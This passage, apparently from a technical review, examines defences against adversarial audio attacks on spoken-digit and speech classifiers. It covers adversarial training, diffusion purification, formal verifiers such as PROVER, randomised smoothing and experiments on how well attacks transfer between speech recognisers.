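Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights so that fewer adversarial examples exist. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training recordings small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small even after an attacker has made each recording as bad as possible:

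min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over |δ| ≤ ε of J(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of N recordings, yᵢ is its label, and no sample of the perturbation δ may exceed ε. The inner maximum is an untargeted attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In practice, nobody can compute the maximum exactly, so a program approximates it with a few steps of PGD. For each batch of recordings, the program runs these steps with the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered recordings correctly. With ten PGD steps, training on each altered recording takes roughly eleven times as much computation as training on an ordinary one.

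Wu and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way with ten PGD steps and the budget of 0.002. It still classified 100% of the clean test clips correctly. Its robust accuracy was 86% under a 10-step attack and 71% under a 100-step attack, so testing with only ten steps would have overstated its robust accuracy by 15 points.

Adversarial training adds no filter or detector that an attacker could overlook, so a white-box attack on the finished network already accounts for the defence. The 71% therefore comes from an adaptive attack. The network was also the only trained defence in the study whose training included adversarial examples of the same type as those used to test it.

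Wu and colleagues also tested a different type of perturbation by limiting its total size, the square root of the sum of its squared samples, to 0.253. This is the total size of a perturbation of 0.002 on every one of 16,000 samples. The attacker can still make any change that the first limit allows, but can also concentrate the same energy in fewer samples. Robust accuracy under 100 steps fell modestly, to 65%, even though the classifier had not trained on this type of perturbation.

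### Purification with a diffusion model

The main subject of Wu's paper is AudioPure, a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before an ordinary classifier receives the recording. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise from sound. Such models normally generate new audio by starting from pure noise and cleaning it in many small steps. AudioPure starts from the suspicious recording instead and adds only a little noise:

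x′ = √a·x + √(1 − a)·z

where x is the recording, z is random noise, and a is slightly below 1. The noise swamps the much quieter perturbation but leaves the word recognisable. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and ideally the perturbation goes with it. The classifier needs no retraining.

The number of diffusion steps controls how much noise AudioPure adds. This table gives robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack:

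| Perturbation budget | No purification | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3% | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 0% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 0% | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

One step is enough to defend against the quietest perturbations but doesn't help against the loudest. Ten steps work about equally well at every loudness, but they add so much noise that the model sometimes can't recognise the digit. The defender has to choose the number of steps without knowing how loud the attack will be.

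With its default of three steps, AudioPure kept 84% robust accuracy under the 100-step attack at a budget of 0.002, compared with 71% for adversarial training. It also kept 84% when the attack was limited by the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each sample. Accuracy on clean audio fell from 100% to 97%. Cleaning the spectrogram with a model adapted from images gave robust accuracy of only 71% under the per-sample limit and 49% under the total-size limit.

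Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure with an adaptive attack that computed gradients through the whole chain, including the diffusion model, and ran several checks for gradient masking. Extending PGD to 150 steps made little difference after about 70, and averaging the gradient over more random draws barely changed the result. A black-box attack left accuracy at 86%, slightly higher than under the white-box attack. If the black-box attack had lowered accuracy more despite having less information, the gradients would probably have been faulty. Adversarial training did better under this black-box attack, with 92% accuracy.

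These checks make the result more credible than a test without an adaptive attack, but 84% is still an upper limit. The gradient comes from a numerical method that works backwards through the purification, and any errors in it would weaken the attack. An attack on AudioPure by a separate team using other methods would be more convincing, but no such study on digits seems to have appeared. Researchers in related fields still use AudioPure for comparison. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) does so for systems that check a speaker's identity, although it wrongly describes the original task as classifying emotion in speech.

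The small vocabulary may also have helped. DiffWave, the diffusion model in AudioPure, has a version trained on the same ten spoken digits. That version only has to turn a noisy recording into a plausible digit, while a purifier for open speech would have to preserve any word a person might say. Wu and colleagues report that AudioPure also worked on another dataset of keywords, but that dataset has a small vocabulary too.

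### Correction by attacking the input again

In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) correct adversarial examples by attacking them again. Many attacks stop as soon as the model's answer changes, to keep the perturbation small, so the altered recording lies just across the decision boundary from the correct label. A second attack, run by the defender to lower the score of the current answer, is likely to move the recording back across that boundary.

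Suppose an attacker has altered a recording of "yes" so that the classifier labels it "no". The defender, who doesn't know the original word, computes the gradient of the loss for the label "no", moves the samples in the direction that makes "no" less likely, and stops when the label changes. The correction has worked if the new label is "yes".

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 recordings of ten command words, 100 of each. They used only recordings that the network had classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it. The method recovered the right word for 97.9% of the recordings attacked with FGSM and for 99.6% to 100% of those attacked with four other white-box methods.

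These percentages assume that a detector has already flagged the recording as adversarial, which favours the defence. If the detector flags an ordinary recording by mistake, the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. The speech experiment did not include a detector. When Morimoto and colleagues combined the method with an existing detector on MNIST images, accuracy on unaltered images was between 83% and 92%, depending on the detector's settings.

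A detector can also fail when the attacker knows about it. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that tells real voices from synthetic ones and applies strong purification only to recordings that a detector flags. Under an attack that accounted for this design, the detector flagged only 33% to 34% of adversarial recordings, so the rest bypassed strong purification. The task was different, but the correction method would have the same problem because it does nothing for unflagged recordings.

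Morimoto and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on the correction step either. An attacker could push the recording further beyond the border, or choose a wrong label whose nearest neighbour is another wrong label. Their MNIST results suggest the second approach could work. When FGSM targeted the label the classifier ranked second, the method corrected 98% to 99% of the images. When FGSM targeted the third, fourth or fifth label, the method corrected only 16% to 30%.

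However, those FGSM perturbations were also two to three times as large. Attacks that refined the perturbation gradually made smaller changes, and the method corrected at least 86% of them even for the fifth-ranked label. An attacker might therefore need more noise to defeat the correction. The command-word experiment used only untargeted attacks, so it does not show how much noise that would take in speech.

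### Lessons from MNIST

A defence that works on simple data may protect less well on more complex data. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Several that made attacks harder on MNIST gave much weaker protection on CIFAR-10, or none.

One of these detectors looked for changes in directions along which ordinary images hardly vary. In MNIST, the pixels near the edge of the image are almost always black, so even a small change there stands out. Attacks changed these pixels because no constraint prevented it. The detector relied on MNIST's black borders, which photographs do not have.

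Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found a similar problem with an adversarially trained network that was then the most successful defence on MNIST. It performed little better than turning every pixel black or white. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an attack can usually change each one by up to 0.3. A black pixel can rise to 0.3 and a white one can fall to 0.7, so a threshold at 0.5 restores both. Because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, the threshold removes most of the perturbation. The same threshold would destroy much of the detail in a photograph.

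Newer results do not always follow this pattern. Morimoto and colleagues quote recovery rates for an earlier correction method, by Kao and colleagues, of 89% to 97% on attacked MNIST images but 58% to 94% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Their own method worked about as well on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, as on MNIST. A defence that works on simple data may therefore also work on more complex data, but its success on the simple data does not show whether it will.

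Spoken digits might offer similar shortcuts, most clearly in the zero padding around AudioMNIST words. An attack that changes every sample adds noise to this padding, so a detector could catch it by checking whether the padding is still zero, much as the image detector detected changes in the black border. The attacker could respond by altering only the word. A recording from a real microphone has background noise throughout, so it contains no such clue.

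Thresholding is less likely to work on sound, because samples take many values on both sides of zero. Keeping only each sample's sign would remove any perturbation smaller than the sample, but it would distort the speech and turn faint noise between words into loud noise. A purifier trained only on digits is another possible shortcut, because it can rely on the vocabulary having only ten words.

No published study appears to have tested whether defences for spoken digits depend on these properties. One simple experiment would be to replace the zeros with recorded room noise, retrain the defence and repeat the attack. Another would be to compare a purifier trained on digits with one trained on general speech, using the same test clips.

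### Using digits to reject defences

A dataset that makes defences look better than they are can still be useful for rejecting them. If a defence fails with ten labels, short recordings and a quiet perturbation, it could only work on a full speech recogniser by becoming more effective as the task became harder. The five filters that left 1% robust accuracy on digits would therefore be poor candidates for a long and expensive study of a full recogniser.

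In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have made slow progress even on toy problems such as small perturbations, and that work on large language models now involves goals that are less clearly defined and harder to measure. If they are right, that is another reason to keep studying the digit task. Researchers can state its perturbation budget exactly and agree on which answers are wrong, yet the best robust accuracy in Wu's 100-step test was 84%, with a perturbation of at most 0.2% of full scale.

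A defence that fails on digits may still work on a full speech recogniser, because a task that is harder for the classifier can also be harder for the attacker. An untargeted attack on a digit classifier succeeds with any of nine wrong answers, whereas a targeted attack on a full recogniser may need every word of a chosen sentence to survive the defence. Hussain and colleagues use this argument to justify testing input-processing defences on full recognisers, even though similar defences had failed on images. They report that some methods that rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech resisted their adaptive attack, while simple compression and filtering did less well. Failure on digits is therefore strong evidence against a defence when the attacker only wants to cause errors, but weaker evidence when the attacker needs a particular sentence.

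## Mathematical proofs of robustness for digit classifiers

A failed attack does not prove that a recording is safe, because a better attack might succeed, and there are too many possible perturbations to test them all. Suppose an attacker may raise, lower or leave unchanged each of the 4,000 samples in a recording of "seven", moving each by at most one step of 16-bit audio. That allows 3⁴⁰⁰⁰ perturbations, a number with more than 1,900 digits. A program called a verifier instead calculates limits on the scores that any of these perturbations could produce. If "seven" still has the highest score in the worst case those limits allow, no attack of this size can succeed, whatever method it uses.

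Most verifiers use loose limits that overestimate the worst case, so a proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists. After both an attack and a proof attempt, a clip may be broken by the attack, proved safe or left undecided. Certified accuracy counts only the clips proved safe.

### Bounds on the front end

Ryou and colleagues' verifier, PROVER, starts with an interval for each audio sample. If a sample is 2,000 and the perturbation budget is 3, the interval runs from 1,997 to 2,003. For every later quantity, from the Fourier transform to the final scores, PROVER keeps a numerical lower and upper bound. It also keeps a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in earlier quantities. This scheme comes from DeepPoly, a verifier for networks without recurrent layers.

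The first part of the front end, up to the Fourier transform, only multiplies samples by fixed numbers and adds them, so linear expressions describe it exactly. The next step, squaring, needs approximation. Suppose a Fourier component x lies between 2 and 4. Its square lies between 4 and 16, and PROVER adds the bounds

6x − 9 ≤ x² ≤ 6x − 8

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, at (2, 4) and (4, 16). The lower line has the same slope and touches the curve in the middle, at x = 3. For any range from l to u, the upper line is (l + u)x − lu and the lower line is (l + u)x − ((l + u)/2)². The gap between them is ((u − l)/2)², so halving the width of the range cuts the gap to a quarter.

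The lines help when a later step combines x² with another term that depends on x, as in x² − 6x. The two lines limit the result to between −9 and −8, which is exactly right. A verifier using only the intervals would have to subtract the largest 6x from the smallest square and the smallest 6x from the largest square, which gives −20 to 4. Those extremes require x to be 2 and 4 at the same time. The same problem occurs in a real front end, where all ten mel bands in a frame depend on the same 256 samples. Intervals alone allow combinations of band energies that no recording could produce.

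The logarithm also causes difficulty because it is undefined for negative numbers. If x lies between 1 and 5, the usual lower line is again 6x − 9, which is −3 at x = 1 and would allow negative energy. PROVER instead uses a flatter line, roughly 4x − 4, which reaches zero at x = 1 and touches the curve at x = 2. If the range of x includes zero, the lower line is zero.

The logarithm curves the other way, so its lower line joins the ends of the curve and its upper line touches the middle. For an energy between 4 and 16, the upper line is 0.1x + 1.30. If every component in a mel band could reach zero within the budget, the band's logarithm would have no finite lower limit, so near-silent frames are hard to certify. This probably affects the recordings in the Free Spoken Digit Dataset less than most, since they have almost no silence at either end.

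### Bounds inside the LSTM

An LSTM unit carries a number called the cell state, c, from frame to frame. For each frame, it computes four values f, i, g and o from the new features and its previous output, and then

c_new = σ(f)·c_old + σ(i)·tanh(g)

h = σ(o)·tanh(c_new)

where h is the unit's output. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) lies between 0 and 1 and works as a gate, so σ(f) controls how much of the old state the unit keeps. Each of the three products depends on two uncertain quantities. Its graph is a curved surface, and the verifier needs one plane below the surface and one above it.

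PROVER finds the lower plane in two steps:

1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible input values. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the plane that stays below the surface at all these points and has the smallest total gap to it.
2. The plane could still rise above the surface between the points. PROVER calculates the largest overshoot exactly, by checking the corners and the few other places where it can occur, and lowers the plane by that amount.

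The upper plane works the same way. A digit recording has about 2,800 such products, so PROVER solves roughly 5,600 small linear programs per recording.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input between −1.2 and 1.2 and two labels. For the correct label, the example's weights give a range of 0.4 to 1.6 for o and about 0.23 to 0.77 for c. The range printed for c, −0.79 to 0.62, does not match those weights. The lower plane for σ(o)·tanh(c) is 0.04·o + 0.46·c + 0.01. At o = 1 and c = 0.5, the true product is 0.34 and the plane gives 0.28.

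These small gaps add up. In the example, the correct label's true lead over the other is always at least about 0.10, but the planes guarantee only that it is at least −0.11, so the proof fails even though the network is robust.

PROVER then tightens the bounds with a refinement step. It splits each rectangle along its diagonals into four triangles and uses points in each triangle to compute an extra plane, which must still be valid over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of the original plane and the four new ones is also a valid bound. Gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, adjusts the weights in this average to make the guaranteed lead as large as possible. In the example, the guaranteed lead rises to 0.01, which is enough for the proof to succeed.

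To finish the proof for "seven", PROVER must show that the score of "seven" minus the score of each other digit is always positive. It writes each difference in terms of the last layer's bounds, replaces those with bounds from the layer before, and continues back to the audio samples, whose intervals are known. It bounds the differences rather than the separate scores because a perturbation that lowers the score of "seven" may also lower the score of "one".

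### Results on spoken digits

Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on their digit classifier with two 32-unit LSTM layers, using the first 100 clips from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset that the classifier got right. With one pair of planes per product, PROVER certified 86 of these clips against perturbations at a relative loudness of −90 dB and 70 at −80 dB. The classifier's clean accuracy was 83.6%, so 86 out of 100 correspond to a certified accuracy of about 72% on all test recordings.

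The number of certified clips depended heavily on the bounds used for the front end. When the researchers replaced the linear bounds on the square and the logarithm with plain intervals, the number fell from 86 to 61 at −90 dB and from 70 to 20 at −80 dB. The network and recordings had not changed, so the clips that lost certification were just as robust as before. Refinement helped most with louder perturbations, and at −70 dB it doubled the number of certified clips.

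They did not report attacks on the same clips, so we don't know how many of the 30 uncertified clips at −80 dB have adversarial examples and how many only needed a tighter proof.

An earlier verifier, POPQORN, could not handle the speech classifiers. On MNIST images, which the network read in seven slices, POPQORN needed an average of 2,160 seconds per image to certify a change to the first slice. PROVER took 65 seconds without refinement and 348 with it. Both verifiers were slowest and least precise for changes early in the sequence, because the approximation errors pass through every later slice. A spoken digit has about 15 frames, roughly twice the number of slices in these images.

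### Later verifiers

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) took another approach, based on zonotopes, which are shapes with flat, parallel sides that represent how uncertain quantities vary together. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022), preserving these relationships was one of the method's main advantages over POPQORN. The researchers present the work as natural language processing, and one of its uses is to find the word in a sentence to which the network's answer is most sensitive.

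Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, distinguish attacks that alter one frame from attacks that alter many. The difference matters in audio because the usual attacks change the whole recording. They describe RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against attacks on many frames, although Ryou and colleagues had already proved robustness results with every sample perturbed. Training a network with RNN-Guard can also make it easier to certify. Across the datasets and networks tested, this raised certified accuracy by 15 to 68 percentage points over other training methods.

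DeepPrism, by Lin and colleagues, builds on PROVER and changes how the verifier chooses its planes. PROVER finds the upper and lower planes separately, while DeepPrism finds both in a single linear program that makes the solid between them small in volume and surface area. The volume depends only on the distance between the planes at the centre of the rectangle. Pairs of planes with different tilts can therefore enclose the same volume, and the surface-area term favours flatter ones.

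The table shows how many of 100 clips each verifier certified, using one pair of planes per product.

| Budget | Digits: RNN-Guard | Digits: PROVER | Digits: DeepPrism | 35 words: RNN-Guard | 35 words: PROVER | 35 words: DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| −85 dB | 11 | 81 | 84 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

DeepPrism certified at most two or three more speech clips than PROVER. Its advantage was much larger on handwritten digits, where in one test it certified 83 images and PROVER certified 45. The speech results give little reason to prefer DeepPrism's new planes.

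Using more planes helped more. Lin and colleagues divided each rectangle into 16 smaller ones and combined the resulting planes as PROVER does. This raised the number of digit clips proved robust at −80 dB from 72 to 85, but the proofs took about 14 times as long. On the 35 words, the same change raised the number from 3 to 6.

Dividing each rectangle in half certified only 61 digit clips at −80 dB in one version, although adding planes should never make the result worse, because the original plane is always among the candidates. Gradient descent evidently doesn't always find good weights, so even the 85 may be lower than the best result possible with these planes.

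### Why 35 words are harder to certify

The gap between 72 and 3 certified clips at −80 dB is far too large to be sampling error. PROVER certified a similar number of clips on the 35 words only when the budget was about 32 times smaller. With refinement, it certified 75 of 100 of these clips at −110 dB, whereas it certified 70 digit clips at −80 dB even without refinement.

Vocabulary is one possible cause, but the two experiments differ in several other ways. Lin and colleagues do not describe their speech networks, but their PROVER results on digits exactly match those of Ryou and colleagues, so they probably used the same designs. The table therefore lists the settings reported by Ryou and colleagues.

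| | Digits | 35 words |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Free Spoken Digit Dataset | Speech Commands |
| Wrong answers to rule out per clip | 9 | 34 |
| Units in the first layer | 40 | 50 |
| Units in each of two LSTM layers | 32 | 50 |
| Window length | 256 samples (32 ms) | 1,024 samples (128 ms) |
| Original sampling rate | 8 kHz | 16 kHz, reduced to 8 kHz |
| Clean accuracy | 83.6% | 80% |
| Speakers | 6 | 2,618 |

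More labels make the proof harder, since a single failed comparison makes it fail for the whole clip. But a rough calculation suggests that the number of comparisons does not explain the whole gap. If the nine comparisons for a digit were independent and equally difficult, each would have to succeed 96.4% of the time for 72% of clips to pass. With 34 comparisons, about 29% of clips would then pass, but only 3% did. The comparisons are not independent, because they share the same approximations, and this would probably make the expected drop even smaller. However, the 35 words include similar pairs such as "three" and "tree", which would make some comparisons harder than any between two digits.

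The longer window may also matter. An attacker can change every sample in phase with one frequency, so that the changes add up in the Fourier transform. With four times as many samples, their sum is four times as large. A steady vowel also grows fourfold, but a noisy sound such as "s" grows only by a factor of about two, because its samples partly cancel. The perturbation is therefore about twice as strong relative to the "s" as it was with the shorter window.

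Network size is less likely to be the main cause. In the image experiments, wider LSTM layers made certification easier, if anything. Ryou and colleagues also applied PROVER to a network with four layers of 256 units that recognises six human activities from motion sensors. The proofs ran faster than those for speech because there were fewer labels to compare. The number of frames had a clearer effect. When images were divided into seven slices instead of four, DeepPrism certified 53 images instead of 83.

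Researchers could separate the effect of vocabulary size from the other differences by training the same network, with the same window, once on the ten digits in Speech Commands and once on all 35 words. Without that experiment, the gap shows that high certified accuracy on one small dataset doesn't guarantee even modest certified accuracy on another, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the extra words.

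### What the certified budgets cover

If a 16-bit clip's loudest sample is at full scale, a limit of −90 dB allows each sample to change by up to 1.04 steps, −80 dB by up to 3.3 steps and −70 dB by up to about 10. Most recordings have lower peaks, so the allowed change is proportionally smaller.

If the perturbation budget is less than one step, the only 16-bit file within it is the original recording. This happens at −90 dB for any clip that peaks below about 31,600, and at −80 dB for any clip that peaks below 10,000. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary 16-bit file at the classifier's own sampling rate cannot change such a clip within the budget, so it is safe without any proof. The guarantee matters only if the attacker can pass fractional sample values directly to the model.

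In the toolbox example described earlier, such an attack changed a digit classifier's answer from "one" to "nine" with a perturbation of a fifth of a step. A proof at −80 dB would rule this out for a clip of ordinary loudness. It would also show that the answer doesn't depend on rounding errors or on tiny numerical differences between two computers.

A certificate at −80 dB doesn't cover audible attacks. The genetic algorithm that fooled a command-word classifier could change samples by up to 255 steps, about 78 times the −80 dB limit for a full-scale recording. Even a harmless change can exceed the limit, since making a full-scale recording 1% louder moves its highest peak by 328 steps, a hundred times the limit, and nobody would hear the difference. The classifier may well handle the louder recording correctly, but the proof doesn't cover it.

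Proofs also differ in where in the system they begin. In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) certified networks that classify types of noise and recordings of Japanese vowels, starting from features that the front end had already extracted. For one network, they certified 75% of the vowel recordings against changes of up to 50% of the mean feature value, and 8% against changes of up to 90%. These budgets cannot be converted to decibels, so they can't be compared directly with PROVER's, although they look much larger. There may also be no sound that an attacker could use to produce the altered features.

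There are also reasons to doubt those percentages. When Pal and Johnson let only one feature change instead of all twelve, the certified share at 50% fell from 75% to 68%. If both tests allowed the same change per feature, the share should not have fallen, because an attacker who can change only one feature has fewer options. Their published rule for products may also be wrong. It multiplies the centres of two ranges and carries over their original widths. Two numbers between 1 and 2 can have a product as large as 4, but the rule gives an upper limit of only 3.25, which is the product of the centres (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) plus the two half-widths of 0.5 each. Unless their program handles products differently, it could certify a recording that has an adversarial example. The planes in PROVER prevent this kind of error.

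### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without tracing a perturbation through the network. The classifier labels many copies of the recording, each with different random noise added to every sample, and the most common label becomes the final answer. If 95% of the noisy copies of "seven" are classified as "seven", a perturbation much quieter than the noise can change that percentage only slightly, because the noisy copies of the altered recording are almost indistinguishable from those of the original.

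Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large the perturbation can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every perturbation whose total size (the root of its summed squares) is less than

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

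where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, R is 1.28σ.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 328 steps, or 1% of full scale. The guaranteed total size is then about 420 steps. Spread evenly over 4,000 samples, that is 6.6 steps per sample, about twice PROVER's −80 dB budget for a full-scale clip. The attacker may also concentrate all 420 steps in a single sample. For this guarantee, the classifier must recognise the digit correctly in at least 90% of copies with clearly audible noise, which usually requires training it on noisy recordings. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier's answer on the noise-free recording.

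The method works with networks of any design and size because it uses only their predictions. A network with millions of LSTM products is no harder to certify than a small one, except that each run takes longer.

Smoothing also needs many runs per recording, because p_A has to be estimated from a sample. If all 100 noisy copies of a recording get the same label, we can say with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits the radius to 1.5σ. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the limit rises to 3.2σ. Smoothing's guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike PROVER's proof, which doesn't depend on sampling in this way.

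As with Pal and Johnson's proofs, the guarantee applies only at the point where the change enters the system. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that adding noise to the waveform, to the features or before a further processing step produces different robustness claims. A radius of 1 in a table of log-mel energies is not comparable to a radius of 1 in the waveform, even for the same classifier and the same recording.

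### Why transcripts are harder to vote on

With only ten possible digits, a vote over the classifier's answers on noisy copies of a recording is easy to decide. Even if the classifier is right on only 60% of the copies, the other 40% are divided among nine labels, and a hundred copies are usually enough to identify the winner. A full speech recogniser may transcribe every copy differently. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models.

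This happens because word errors compound. If a recogniser gets each word right 90% of the time and errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word sentence perfectly only 12% of the time. At 80% per word, the figure is about 1%. The correct transcript might still be the most common one, but establishing that would take thousands of runs.

Olivier and Raj measured the effect of noise on DeepSpeech2, a full speech recogniser, using unattacked sentences from LibriSpeech. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised the word error rate from 9.7% to 27%, and a majority vote over 100 transcripts left it at 27%. With twice as much noise, the vote raised the rate from 63% to 69%.

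Voting on each word with a program called ROVER gave better results. The US standards institute NIST introduced ROVER in 1997 to combine the output of several recognisers. It lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. If three copies give "turn the light on", "turn a light on" and "turn the night on", no transcript has a majority, but the word-by-word vote gives "turn the light on". With 16 copies, ROVER reduced the word error rate at the lower noise level from 27% to 20%. When the recogniser was also trained on noisy speech, the error rate fell to 9%.

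The word-by-word vote doesn't come with Cohen's guarantee, which requires a fixed set of labels. Olivier and Raj therefore turned the transcript into a yes-or-no question. They choose a reference sentence and a limit k, and ask whether the recogniser's output on a noisy copy has a word error rate below k against that sentence. This question has only two answers, so the formula applies again. If the answer is "yes" with probability p, which must be above one half, then it remains "yes" more than half the time for every perturbation smaller than

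R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p))

This guarantee is weaker than the one for a digit. If k is 20%, an attacker may still change one word in a ten-word sentence, and removing "not" can reverse its meaning. A smaller k rules out more such changes, but it also lowers p and therefore the radius.

Olivier and Raj proved this result but did not compute a certificate for any recording. An informative certificate would have needed tens of thousands of runs per sentence, more than they could manage with a large recogniser on a single graphics card. That many runs is practical for a small digit classifier.

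## Controlled experiments on whether attacks transfer between models

An attacker who cannot see inside a model can train a similar one, called a surrogate, compute adversarial examples on it, and submit them to the real system. An example transfers if it fools the real system too. Transfer would turn any white-box attack into a black-box attack that needs no queries. Targeted examples often transfer between image classifiers, even those with quite different designs. For speech, two surveys from 2020 and 2021 reached opposite conclusions.

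### The two surveys

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, reviewed attacks on full speech recognisers and on systems that identify speakers. Few earlier papers had tested for transfer, so they ran an experiment in which they trained many copies of DeepSpeech, a full recogniser, on LibriSpeech. Each copy took about two days to train and reached a word error rate of 8%. Some copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, and others were trained with the same seed as well.

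They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech recognisers to alter these recordings so that one copy would transcribe them as one of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 resulting clips produced the chosen phrase on another copy, and the phrase never appeared among the ten most likely transcripts. None of the 239,968 clips made with PGD succeeded either.

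These totals exaggerate the size of the experiment, because one search could supply several versions of the same recording with the same target phrase. The first test had only 1,078 combinations of recording and phrase. If each combination counts as one independent trial, zero successes would still put the true success rate below about 0.3%.

Attacks failed to transfer even between copies with the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to graphics processors, which do not always carry out parallel calculations in the same order. This causes tiny differences that grow during training, so the copies end up with different decision boundaries.

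Some attacks with easier targets did transfer. For a recording of "Mary had a little lamb", an easier target than "open the door" might be the model's second most likely transcript, perhaps "Mary belittled a lamb". When the target was the second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the quieter examples transferred, as did 40% of the louder ones, which the surrogate transcribed with more confidence. When the target was the third most likely transcript, 3% of the quieter examples and 31% of the louder ones transferred.

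Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the idea that speech recognisers inherently resist transfer. They suspected that the perturbations had fitted one copy of DeepSpeech too closely. They ran the same kind of gradient attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0, but added a noise model and a band-pass filter to the search, so that the perturbation had to keep working when the sound changed. They started from two-second clips of songs and tried ten phrases, five of which transferred:

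| Target phrase | Clips that fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Of these, also fooled DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Of these, also fooled Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

For most phrases, more clips fooled Microsoft's commercial service than fooled the next version of DeepSpeech. This is hard to explain if transfer depends mainly on how similar two models are.

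The experiment was small, however. All the clips for a phrase came from successive steps of one search, so 140 successes out of 141 is closer to one independent success than to 140. The perturbations were also loud, with signal-to-noise ratios from about 4 to 12 dB. At 4 dB, the perturbation has 40% as much energy as the song.

Chen and colleagues also counted a clip as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcripts or Microsoft's five. That lenient rule cannot explain the disagreement, because the first survey also checked the top ten. Loudness is a more plausible explanation, although the PGD clips in the first survey may also have been loud. Their limit was 5%, which is 1,638 steps of 16-bit audio if that means 5% of full scale. Repeating the search on the same songs without the noise model and the filter would show how much they contributed.

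### Nine spoken digits as a model of a full recogniser

In 2022, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues used an ablation study, removing or replacing one part of a system at a time, to investigate why attacks transfer poorly between speech recognisers (*Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*). They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. It was also 0% between copies of wav2letter, a full recogniser with no recurrent network. Because no single change raised the rate above zero, they could not tell from these systems which parts affect transfer.

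The team therefore switched to the spoken words "one" to "nine" from Speech Commands. They built each model as a small version of a full speech recogniser rather than as an ordinary digit classifier. A front end computes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), and a recurrent network processes the frames in order and outputs a character for each. The system then merges repeated characters, so "oonnnee" becomes "one".

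Each model had about 250,000 weights. The team did not use dropout, which switches off random units during training, and used simple recurrent units instead of LSTMs. They trained five copies with the same data, settings and random seed. The copies averaged 95% accuracy and agreed with one another on 92% of recordings.

The attack minimised the squared size of the perturbation plus the loss for the target digit, with no upper limit on the perturbation. It used only recordings that all five copies had classified correctly, and tried to turn each digit into each of the others. Each search ran for 500 steps, and every 50 steps it saved a clip if the surrogate gave the wrong digit with more than 99% confidence. This produced 4,050 clips, from perhaps as few as 405 separate searches. A transfer counted as successful if another copy gave the same wrong digit.

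On average, 42% of the clips transferred. Abdullah and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, trained five new copies after each change, and repeated the attack:

| Change | Accuracy | Agreement between copies | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of speech | 93% | 92% | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
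| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a character per frame | not reported | not reported | 99% |
| 30 words instead of nine | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Four digits per recording instead of one | 95% | 86% | 4% |

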